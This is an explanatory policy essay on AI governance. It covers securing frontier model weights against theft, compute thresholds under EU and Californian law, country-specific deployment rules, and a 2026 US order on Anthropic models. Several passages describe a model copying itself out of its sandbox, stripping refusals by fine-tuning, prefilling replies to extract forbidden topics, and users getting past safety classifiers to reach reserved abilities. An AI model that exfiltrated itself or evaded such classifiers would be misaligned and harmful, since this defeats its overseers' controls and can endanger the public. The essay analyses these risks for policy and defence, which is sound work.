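Someone who steals a model's weights from a server in Oregon can run the model in any country with enough chips. The stolen copy lacks the developer's filters, account checks and usage logs, and a little further training can remove its refusals. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

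People in Lyon therefore depend on security in Oregon as much as on security in France. If a law protects the model itself, and not only the copies in one country, a developer can comply only by securing every copy. This makes security the clearest example of an indivisible duty. To exclude its other markets, the developer would have to build a separate model for them, which will usually cost more than better security.

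### The weakest link

Suppose ten data centres hold the same weights, and each has a 1% chance per year of having them stolen, independently of the others. The chance that none of the ten has a theft that year is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one theft is 9.6%. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Yearly chance of theft at each site | Chance of at least one theft |
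|---|---|
| Ten sites at 1% | 9.6% |
| One site at 0.1%, nine at 1% | 8.7% |
| Nine sites at 0.1%, one at 1% | 1.9% |
| Ten sites at 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Nine sites at 0.1%, one at 10% | 10.8% |

Securing one site barely reduces the risk, since even deleting its copy of the weights would leave a risk of 8.6% from the others. Once nine sites are secure, the tenth accounts for about half of the remaining risk, and carelessness there can expose the weights despite the security at the other nine.

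Real sites are not independent, because they often share software and administrators. One stolen password might open several of them, and better fences at a single site would not help. A patient thief also looks for the worst-guarded copy, so money spent on the other nine mostly changes where the theft happens. RAND likewise warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

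Extra copies also make it less effective to limit how much data a site can send out, which is one of the more promising defences against theft. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so such a limit can slow a thief down. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware allows one megabyte per second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But a thief inside ten such sites could take a different tenth from each and finish in just over two days. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

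### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The duty has no exception for copies outside the EU. The preamble extends it to the model's whole lifecycle where appropriate, and mentions accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as well as theft (AI Act Service Desk, *Recital 115*).

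The Code of Practice partly defines "adequate". Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company sets a Security Goal stating which attackers it means to keep out. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The Code does not name foreign governments. A company whose model would obviously interest an intelligence service ought to count that service as an expected threat actor, but the company makes that judgement first and then explains it to the AI Office in its Model Report.

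The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal. A company should, among other things:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- limit who can enter the data centres, and inspect the sites for intruders
- check the backgrounds of people who could get access to the weights
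- run models inside sandboxes, so that a model cannot copy itself out

Companies may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. The register matters most for the weakest-link problem, because a company needs to know where every copy is to guard it.

American state law mainly requires developers to describe their security. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer. It sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could in principle meet this requirement by honestly describing weak security. A single document can cover both the EU Code's requirements and SB 53's, and METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template for one.

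When companies publish their security measures, thieves can read about them too. SB 53 lets companies redact details to protect cybersecurity, and Anthropic redacts parts of its public *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly for this reason. In a proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) says that transparency alone is not sufficient for advanced AI.

### RAND's levels and the developers' claims

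RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
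| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network |

The attackers the Code names correspond roughly to SL3. The Code cites RAND's report as guidance that companies can measure themselves against, but does not require any particular level. The experts behind the levels largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their opinions on the top two levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that nothing would seriously hinder a determined major state.

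Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025). The standard requires a model to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights, in the words of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but that same month Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026). Since SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, ASL-3 may fall somewhat short of it.

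Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research, it says safety would probably require something like SL4. But it presents SL4 as a recommendation for the whole industry that Anthropic cannot commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

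Outsiders know less about the industry as a whole. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, says that companies do not publicly state their security levels and that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. That practice would fail SL2, although the speaker expects it to become rarer.

No leading developer appears to have reached SL5, which RAND judged impossible in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of SL5 requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. AI models are also getting better at breaking into networks. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), offensive cyber capabilities were the biggest reason for changes in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, including changes to its appendix on weight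 security. A developer that keeps the same security measures may therefore become more vulnerable to weight theft.

### Copies in other countries

Every data centre that a developer adds to serve users needs its own copy of the weights. If each well-guarded site has a 0.1% chance of theft, going from ten sites to twenty raises the total risk from about 1% to about 2%.

Some of those sites will be under foreign law. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state would steal weights in secret. It also warns that companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil will find weights much harder to protect. A foreign company that rents a data centre in such a country has the same problem. The government could order the operator to open the building, or it could send soldiers, and RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes "military takeover".

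Confidential computing offers a partial defence. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the data centre's operator should not be able to read. RAND includes it in SL4, and the Code calls for it "as appropriate". However, Thiergart and colleagues note that vendors do not claim that commercial versions withstand physical attacks on the chip, and a host government would have physical access to the chips.

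The safest choice is to keep the weights out of such a country and serve its users from a neighbouring one. A law that requires companies to process data locally can prevent this. The developer then has to leave the market or put a copy of the weights in the country, and the extra copy increases the risk for people in countries that had no say in the law.

At SL5, security starts to conflict with selling the model. The draft standard, which is designed for training and internal use, requires the network that holds the weights to be cut off from the outside world. It also requires each group of machines with direct access to the weights to be inside one building, which may make training across several sites infeasible. RAND likewise exempts the copies that serve customers from complete isolation, and says that protecting them at SL5 needs more research. If a government required SL5 today for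 every copy of a model, the developer might have to withdraw the model from customers everywhere.

### Rules that stop at the border

A legislature might prefer to regulate only the data centres on its own territory, where its inspectors can go. Suppose a country with one of the ten sites requires the operator to cut the risk there from 1% to 0.1%. The developer can comply without changing anything at the other nine, so the rule is easy to confine to one country, but the people it is meant to protect still face an overall risk of 8.7%. If the developer moves the copy across the border to avoid the expense, the overall risk stays at 9.6%.

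The AI Act avoids this mistake by regulating the model, but it cannot give European officials the right to enter a building in Texas, so they have to rely largely on documents. The Code helps by requiring companies to send the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews. However, it calls for such reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company that considers its expertise adequate may have no reports to send.

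Splitting the model into regional versions late in training does not help a developer confine the duty to one version either. If the developer post-trains one version for Europe and another for America, a thief who takes the American version still gets nearly everything that made the European one dangerous.

### When there is nothing left to steal

Under the Code, a developer's duty to secure a model's weights ends when it publishes or securely deletes them. Once the weights are public, guarding the developer's own copies serves no purpose. A developer could therefore avoid the expense of security by publishing the weights, but it may do so only if it judges the resulting risk acceptable under the Code's other commitments.

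The Code also exempts any model less capable than a model whose weights are already public. The exemption is sensible, because a thief would gain little that isn't already freely available. It also means that a company can end the security duties of companies in other countries by publishing the weights of a more capable model, whatever its own government requires.

Even if a model's weights are perfectly secured, others can still copy its abilities. American agencies warned in September 2026 that six firms based in China had used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation needs only the model's answers, which any customer can collect, so the defence is to monitor accounts. The weakest-link problem applies here too, since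 a firm that cannot open accounts in one country can try another. Rivals can also learn how a developer trains its models, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that an employee can give away some techniques in a short conversation.

### Who gains and who pays

When one government makes a developer guard every copy of a model's weights, people in every country are safer, so other governments might be tempted to wait for someone else to act. Suppose a theft would do $20 billion of damage worldwide, a quarter of it in the EU, and securing all ten sites costs $500 million a year. Cutting the annual chance of theft from 9.6% to 1% avoids about $1.7 billion of expected damage a year, more than three times the cost. But the EU's share is only about $430 million, so if European taxpayers had to pay for the security, the EU would do better to wait for another government to act.

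Under Article 55, the developer pays for security and can pass the cost on to customers and shareholders around the world. If Europeans bear a quarter of that cost, they spend $125 million and gain $430 million. European governments are therefore less tempted to wait than they would be if the defence were publicly funded. The temptation is stronger for the developer's home government because more of the cost falls on its own investors and researchers, though it may also lose the most if a rival state gets the weights.

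Governments have more reason to leave the checking to each other, because inspecting a developer's security takes scarce experts and public money, and a second inspection adds little if the first was competent. The danger is that each government assumes another has looked closely, when one has only the company's own report and another has only a redacted framework.

The weakest-link problem also applies across companies. If three developers have equally capable models and each faces the original 9.6% risk, the chance that a thief gets at least one model is 26%. That chance falls to 19% if one developer secures all its sites, and to 3% if all three do. This supports Anthropic's argument that a single company can reduce the risk only to a limited extent, and its request that countries harmonise their rules. It is a weaker excuse for delay, because a fall from 26% to 19% is still worthwhile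 and a company that guards its weights also protects its own investment.

The EU can regulate the security of all three developers if they all sell there. If one does not, only its home government and the countries where it does business can make it improve its security, even though a theft of its weights would also endanger Europeans.

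## Rules on computing power

Many of the testing and security duties on frontier models apply only if training used more than a certain amount of computation, called a compute threshold. A threshold changes very little by itself, because it only determines which models a law covers. "Compute rules" can also mean duties to report a training run to a government, which give regulators information, or controls on the chips and data centres a run needs, which can prevent the run from happening.

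### Counting the computation

Laws count training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The EU and California now use these thresholds:

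| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 FLOP | The Commission normally treats the model as general-purpose if it generates language, or makes images or video from text |
| EU | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model carries systemic risk |
| California | 10^26 FLOP | The model counts as a frontier model |

The lowest threshold is only a rough guide. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

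The count for the two higher thresholds is cumulative. California's count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The European Commission asks providers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts. Safety tests and failed experiments do not count. Both jurisdictions count computation regardless of where it took place, so a developer that does half of a run in Texas and half in Norway adds the two halves together.

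For many language models, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. For each token, the computer uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

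6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 36% of California's, so the same model can face the EU's heaviest duties while falling outside SB 53. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this example. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves. For example, 16,000 chips running at 50% of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations per second in total, so the run takes 53 days and passes 10^25 operations on the fifteenth day. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

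### Telling the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or within two weeks of learning that it will. The second condition usually applies first, because a company has to reserve the chips before it can start training. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate total compute before pretraining begins.

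Suppose the developer in the example, which intends to sell in Europe, settles its plan on 4 January 2027 and starts pretraining on 25 January. Its notification is due by 18 January, a week before the run begins and three weeks before the run passes the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the moment of reasonable certainty one to three weeks before the final pretraining run. They add that a notification this early may be of little use for assessing risk, because there is no model to test yet. They propose that developers send more detail when training ends, and again once the model is final.

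The notification can be short, giving the estimated computation to two significant figures and explaining the method. A developer can argue in the same filing that its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk, for example because its expected test scores are well below those of the best models. This argument cannot rely on the developer's safeguards, and the duties continue while the European Commission decides. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so people outside Europe can learn which models it has classified this way.

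### Modifying another company's model

Under the Commission's rough test, an independent modifier becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses a third of the original training computation. For the model in the example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which by the same formula is equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens.

If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Suppose a Korean firm trains the model on another 2 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer has disclosed its total, the firm is well below a third of that total and has no obligations as a provider. If the developer has not disclosed it and the firm cannot estimate it, the firm is above the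 substitute figure and must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its version.

The Commission chose a relative test because adding the same data to a large model takes more computation than adding it to a small one. But computation is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Training the example model on another 300 million tokens takes 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the original run, and that may be more than enough to remove its refusals. Because the one-third figure is only a rough test, the Commission could still treat a company that did this as a provider, but it would have to justify the decision on other grounds.

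### What crossing a threshold changes abroad

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls under EU duties to notify regulators in Brussels and to secure the model's weights. Notification does not change the service in Canada, but securing the weights protects Canadians too, because that duty covers every copy of the model. If the EU lowered the threshold, more models would fall under both duties, but notification would still have no effect in Canada.

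A threshold could directly affect foreign customers in one way, by leading a developer to train a smaller model for everyone. Suppose a smaller developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cuts it to 9 × 10^24 to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties. Canadians then get the smaller model too, because training a larger one for them would take a second run. This is likely only near the threshold, since the largest developers would have to give up most of their model's abilities to get below it. Cutting the run also doesn't guarantee that the developer avoids the duties, because the Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk whatever its training computation.

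### Chips and data centres

A government that regulates hardware can act before anyone sells a model. It can refuse a data centre planning permission or electricity, inspect the building, or make the operator report what its customers are running. The leading American developers do most of their training in the United States, so the US government has this power over them. The EU mostly lacks it, and its power comes from developers wanting to sell to customers in Europe.

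Developers can respond to rules on data centres by moving their training runs elsewhere, though moving would not help them avoid a compute threshold. Suppose a country requires an inspection of every run above 10^25 FLOP on its territory, and the inspection costs a developer $20 million in fees and delay. If the developer can rent equivalent chips across the border for an extra $5 million, it will train there and still sell the finished model in the first country. Training is easier to move than most of the business because it does not have to be near customers. A country that wants its rule to remain effective when developers move has to apply it to sales as well.

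The largest training runs are harder to relocate. Few sites have enough chips and power, and those that do are often fully booked, so a developer in the middle of a project may have to accept the host's terms, though it has more choice about where to build next. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. A country that drives away new data centres could therefore lose most of its share of the world's computing power, and the leverage it brings, within a couple of years.

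A state that supplies chips has a different kind of leverage because it can decide who gets them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including some made abroad with American technology, and it has changed the limits several times. The chip designer Nvidia responded to the first limits with the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips, and kept selling the faster original elsewhere. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The United States extended the limits to the H800 in October 2023. In the earlier model's terms, *w* was enormous, since Nvidia would have lost much of its advantage with its best customers by selling the slower chip everywhere. The first limits therefore led it to make a separate version for China instead of changing the chip worldwide.

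Export controls mainly affect who can train a large model. They place few limits on how a company with enough chips trains one, and a supplier has less control after the sale, when the buyer may resell the chips or rent them out over the internet. Controls built into the chips would be harder to escape by moving, because they would move with the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a design called FlexHEG that could let an operator prove its chips had not performed certain operations. The design is at an early stage, so no regulator can rely on it yet.

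### Too many models above the threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was meant to single out the most advanced models of 2023. GPT-4, released that year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By around mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above the threshold and could not rule out another 22 that were probably below it. Erben and colleagues report that the computation used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier would equal roughly a hundredth of the computation used in the largest run three years later.

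Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which would match California's, and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That threshold would probably not single out so few models for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

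Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's median projection, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet it, so a regulator could examine each one properly. But a developer could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much computing power its rivals were using. A model also does not become harmless because someone else has trained a bigger one. It may become less of a concern if society has had time to build defences, which is one reason Erben and colleagues give for raising thresholds over time.

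The Commission can change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but that in April 2026 it had not committed to a change. Until the threshold changes, the developer of an older or weaker model can use the procedure for contesting the model's classification. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the developer of the 3.6 × 10^25 model in the example has a stronger case each year.

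### Capable models below it

A threshold can also miss models that deserve attention, and raising it means missing more of them. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the same threshold may miss some of these models while covering others that don't deserve attention.

More computation now goes into post-training. The cumulative counts include it, but it makes the total a weaker indicator of what the model can do. Erben and colleagues report that computation used after pretraining correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one task. This matters because regulators often worry about a particular task, such as making a virus.

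Neither count includes inference, the computation a model uses to answer customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute threshold attaches duties to inference, and it calls training thresholds a useful but insufficient pre-screen. Modern models can often solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP. A billion such answers take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the training total.

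*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. The total computation used for all customers' queries would mostly reflect the model's popularity, so a regulator would learn more from how much computation one user can spend on one problem. Developers know this figure before launch, and it can differ by country, so a rule based on it would be easier to confine to one market than a rule based on training.

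Distillation is a larger gap in the EU's count, because the European Commission leaves out the computation used to train the parent model. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of private training data, and its developer uses them to train a 30-billion-parameter model. Generating the data takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24. The total is 9.8 × 10^24, just below the threshold, but it would be 4.6 × 10^25 if the parent's training were included.

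A developer that distils its own large model into a small one may not escape the duties, because the Commission may treat the small model as a later stage of the large one. A separate company that distils someone else's model is more likely to avoid them. Small models can be quite capable, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but it has to learn about the model first.

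### Runs spread over several sites

Developers can also divide a run among several data centres. Reinforcement learning makes this easier, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, because the machines need to exchange weight updates less often. Spreading a run does not lower the legal total, but it makes the total harder to check. If four sites in four countries each do a quarter of the example run, each performs 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The operator of any one site sees a run below the EU's threshold, although the whole run is well above it.

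Erben and colleagues propose that developers report two estimates of training computation, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, so that regulators can look for discrepancies. This helps with runs that developers have declared. To find undeclared runs, governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, but Erben and colleagues consider the EU's legal authority for this unclear, and most such checks would need cooperation between countries. Public test scores are a weak substitute because Epoch AI's estimates of training computation from them were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is too imprecise for a model near the threshold.

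The study also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since launched a whistleblower tool. An engineer who worked on the whole run may know the total computing power used, which none of the operators of the four data centres could calculate.

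## Rules on deployment, and when they cannot be confined to one country

Since August 2026 the AI Act has required developers to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A developer can limit that notice to users with European internet addresses. It can also ask for a user's age or switch off voice cloning based on the user's location.

Such rules are easy to confine to one country, but companies don't always do so. Showing a notice to everyone takes almost no work, while maintaining two versions of a page takes a little, so a company may show the notice everywhere simply because nobody minds it.

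Labels on AI-generated content can cross borders even when a company applies them locally. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, and systems already on sale in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. A developer could mark only the pictures it makes for Europeans, but they keep the mark when someone in Lyon emails them to San Diego.

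### Blocked services and late launches

Italy was the first Western country to make a developer withdraw a chatbot. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, told people too little about that collection and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian users the next day and restored it on 28 April.

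People elsewhere kept using ChatGPT throughout. To restore service in Italy, OpenAI asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Three days before service resumed, it also gave users in every country a setting that kept their chats out of training. The timing suggests some connection, though OpenAI may have planned the setting anyway. The authority had objected to the training data, which was the same for users everywhere, but it let ChatGPT return after changes to the service, without requiring OpenAI to train a new model.

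Some users also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions.

Companies have also kept products out of the EU before any regulator ordered it:

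| Product | Withheld from | Period | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Users in the EU | March to July 2023 | Privacy |
| Meta's social network Threads | Users in the EU | July to December 2023 | Competition |
| Apple Intelligence | iPhones and iPads in the EU | October 2024 to March 2025 | Competition |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that read images | Developers in the EU | From September 2024 | Privacy |

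None of the companies held back its launch elsewhere. Apple divided its market by device as well as by country. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, covered Apple's operating systems for phones and tablets but not for computers, so Mac owners in the EU could use Apple Intelligence from October 2024. Meta delayed Threads, which is not an AI product, in the EU because the same law limited its use of Instagram data, according to Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025).

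Rules on AI safety explain none of these delays. All four disputes started before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The companies' own explanations also call for some caution, because a company that dislikes a law has reason to blame it for a late launch. The main evidence that EU safety rules cause delays is Bertuzzi's expectation that some advanced models will arrive a few weeks late. The clearest interruptions on safety grounds came in June 2026, when the US government restricted two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. These interruptions affected customers worldwide.

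Delays are more common than permanent withdrawal, partly because these companies earn a large share of their revenue in Europe. Competition Policy International puts that share at 22% for Meta and 24% for Apple. An online service that already sells everywhere also can't redirect its sales to another market, as a car exporter can. Some companies instead make a version for Europe alone. After EU competition rulings, Microsoft released a version of Windows without its media player and later one without its browser, but few customers wanted either.

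Meta uses the Llama 3.2 licence to withhold the image-reading models from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The text-only models in the same release remain available to them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, has the same exclusion, which covers the whole family because all its models read images. The Chinese company Tencent has published models under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea.

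Developers in other countries received the same Llama files they would have received without EU law. Meta's exclusion does not apply to end users of products built on Llama, so an American firm may build an app on it and sell the app in France. That probably makes the exclusion too narrow to pass the European Commission's test for keeping a model off the EU market. The licence also does not technically prevent a developer in Lyon from downloading the files from someone else's website, so Meta would have to find and sue that developer to enforce it.

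### Rules that prescribe a result

Some laws require an outcome and leave the method to the developer. Whether compliance affects customers abroad then depends on where in the product the developer makes the change.

The EU's ban on "nudification" is a recent example. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

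The ban covers more than apps made for the purpose. It also catches a general image generator if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against them. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, lists safeguards a provider might use. They fall at different stages of production:

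| Safeguard | What it changes | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Removing images from the training data | Training set | Everyone who uses the model |
| Training the model to refuse | Weights | Everyone, unless the developer forks the model late |
| Screening requests and finished images | Service | Users in countries where the developer turns the screen on |
| Detecting abuse and restricting use | Accounts | Users whom the developer restricts |

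A developer could therefore obey the ban with a filter that applies only to EU users. Few large companies would want to defend leaving it off elsewhere, and child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries anyway. But companies do sometimes vary restrictions by country. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had made sexualised pictures of real people, the social network X said it had stopped Grok's account on the platform from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users. X said it would block the generation of new images of real people in such clothing only where they were illegal.

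A strict standard of reliability can lead a developer to change a model's weights even though the law never requires it. The EU requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden images, and providers must correct known ways around them. If users keep defeating a screen, the developer may have to train the model itself to refuse, and Canadians will probably get the retrained model too. A screen that works is enough, however, because the preamble says the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

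China's content rules leave a similar choice. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid content such as incitement to overthrow the state, and require content to uphold "core socialist values". A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the problem by measures such as further training. Under the 2024 security standard, a model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from meeting the standard with a model that refuses everything.

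DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, appears to have restricted its model's answers both in training and in its app. In early 2025, users saw the app begin to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and then replace the answer with an apology. A filter in the service made the replacement. People who downloaded the model's weights got whatever DeepSeek had trained into the model, but not the filter.

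Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, measured which topic restrictions remained in downloadable weights. They wrote the opening of a model's reply so that the model would continue with a list of subjects it avoids, then used each list to search for more. They first tried this on Tülu 3, an American model with published training data, and recovered 31 of 36 known forbidden topics with 1,000 prompts. They then compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with two models derived from it, one that DeepSeek had trained further and one from the American company Perplexity.

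DeepSeek's version showed signs of political censorship. On some sensitive questions, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave an answer in line with the Chinese government's position. The restriction most likely came from the training DeepSeek added, since the original model was American. The study tested a 70-billion-parameter model, not DeepSeek's largest, and it cannot show whether DeepSeek intended the restriction for foreigners or had no reason to make a version without it.

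Perplexity had trained its version on about 40,000 prompts to remove the censorship, and it answered freely. But when the researchers compressed it to use less memory, some of the refusals returned. A Chinese rule can therefore affect people abroad through the model's weights, though a foreign company can undo most of the effect for far less than a new model would cost.

### One model sold as two products

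On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions for different users, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing defensive security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and step in when a request looks dangerous. The first version of Fable, released in June, sent blocked requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The two products diverge about as late as possible, and offering the second requires only the classifiers and staff to check who is applying.

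A government could write a similar rule, for example that only vetted laboratories may get detailed help with virology. A developer could apply the rule only in that country and offer the unrestricted product everywhere else. The model's weights would not prevent this, though the developer might prefer not to do it.

The dangerous abilities are still in the weights, however, so a Fable user who gets past the classifiers may reach some of the abilities Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers. In June 2026 the US government concluded that someone had done this.

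### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on Friday afternoon, ordered Anthropic to suspend access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

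Anthropic disputed the danger. It later tested the technique on other models and reported that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

#### The legal instrument

The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

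Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

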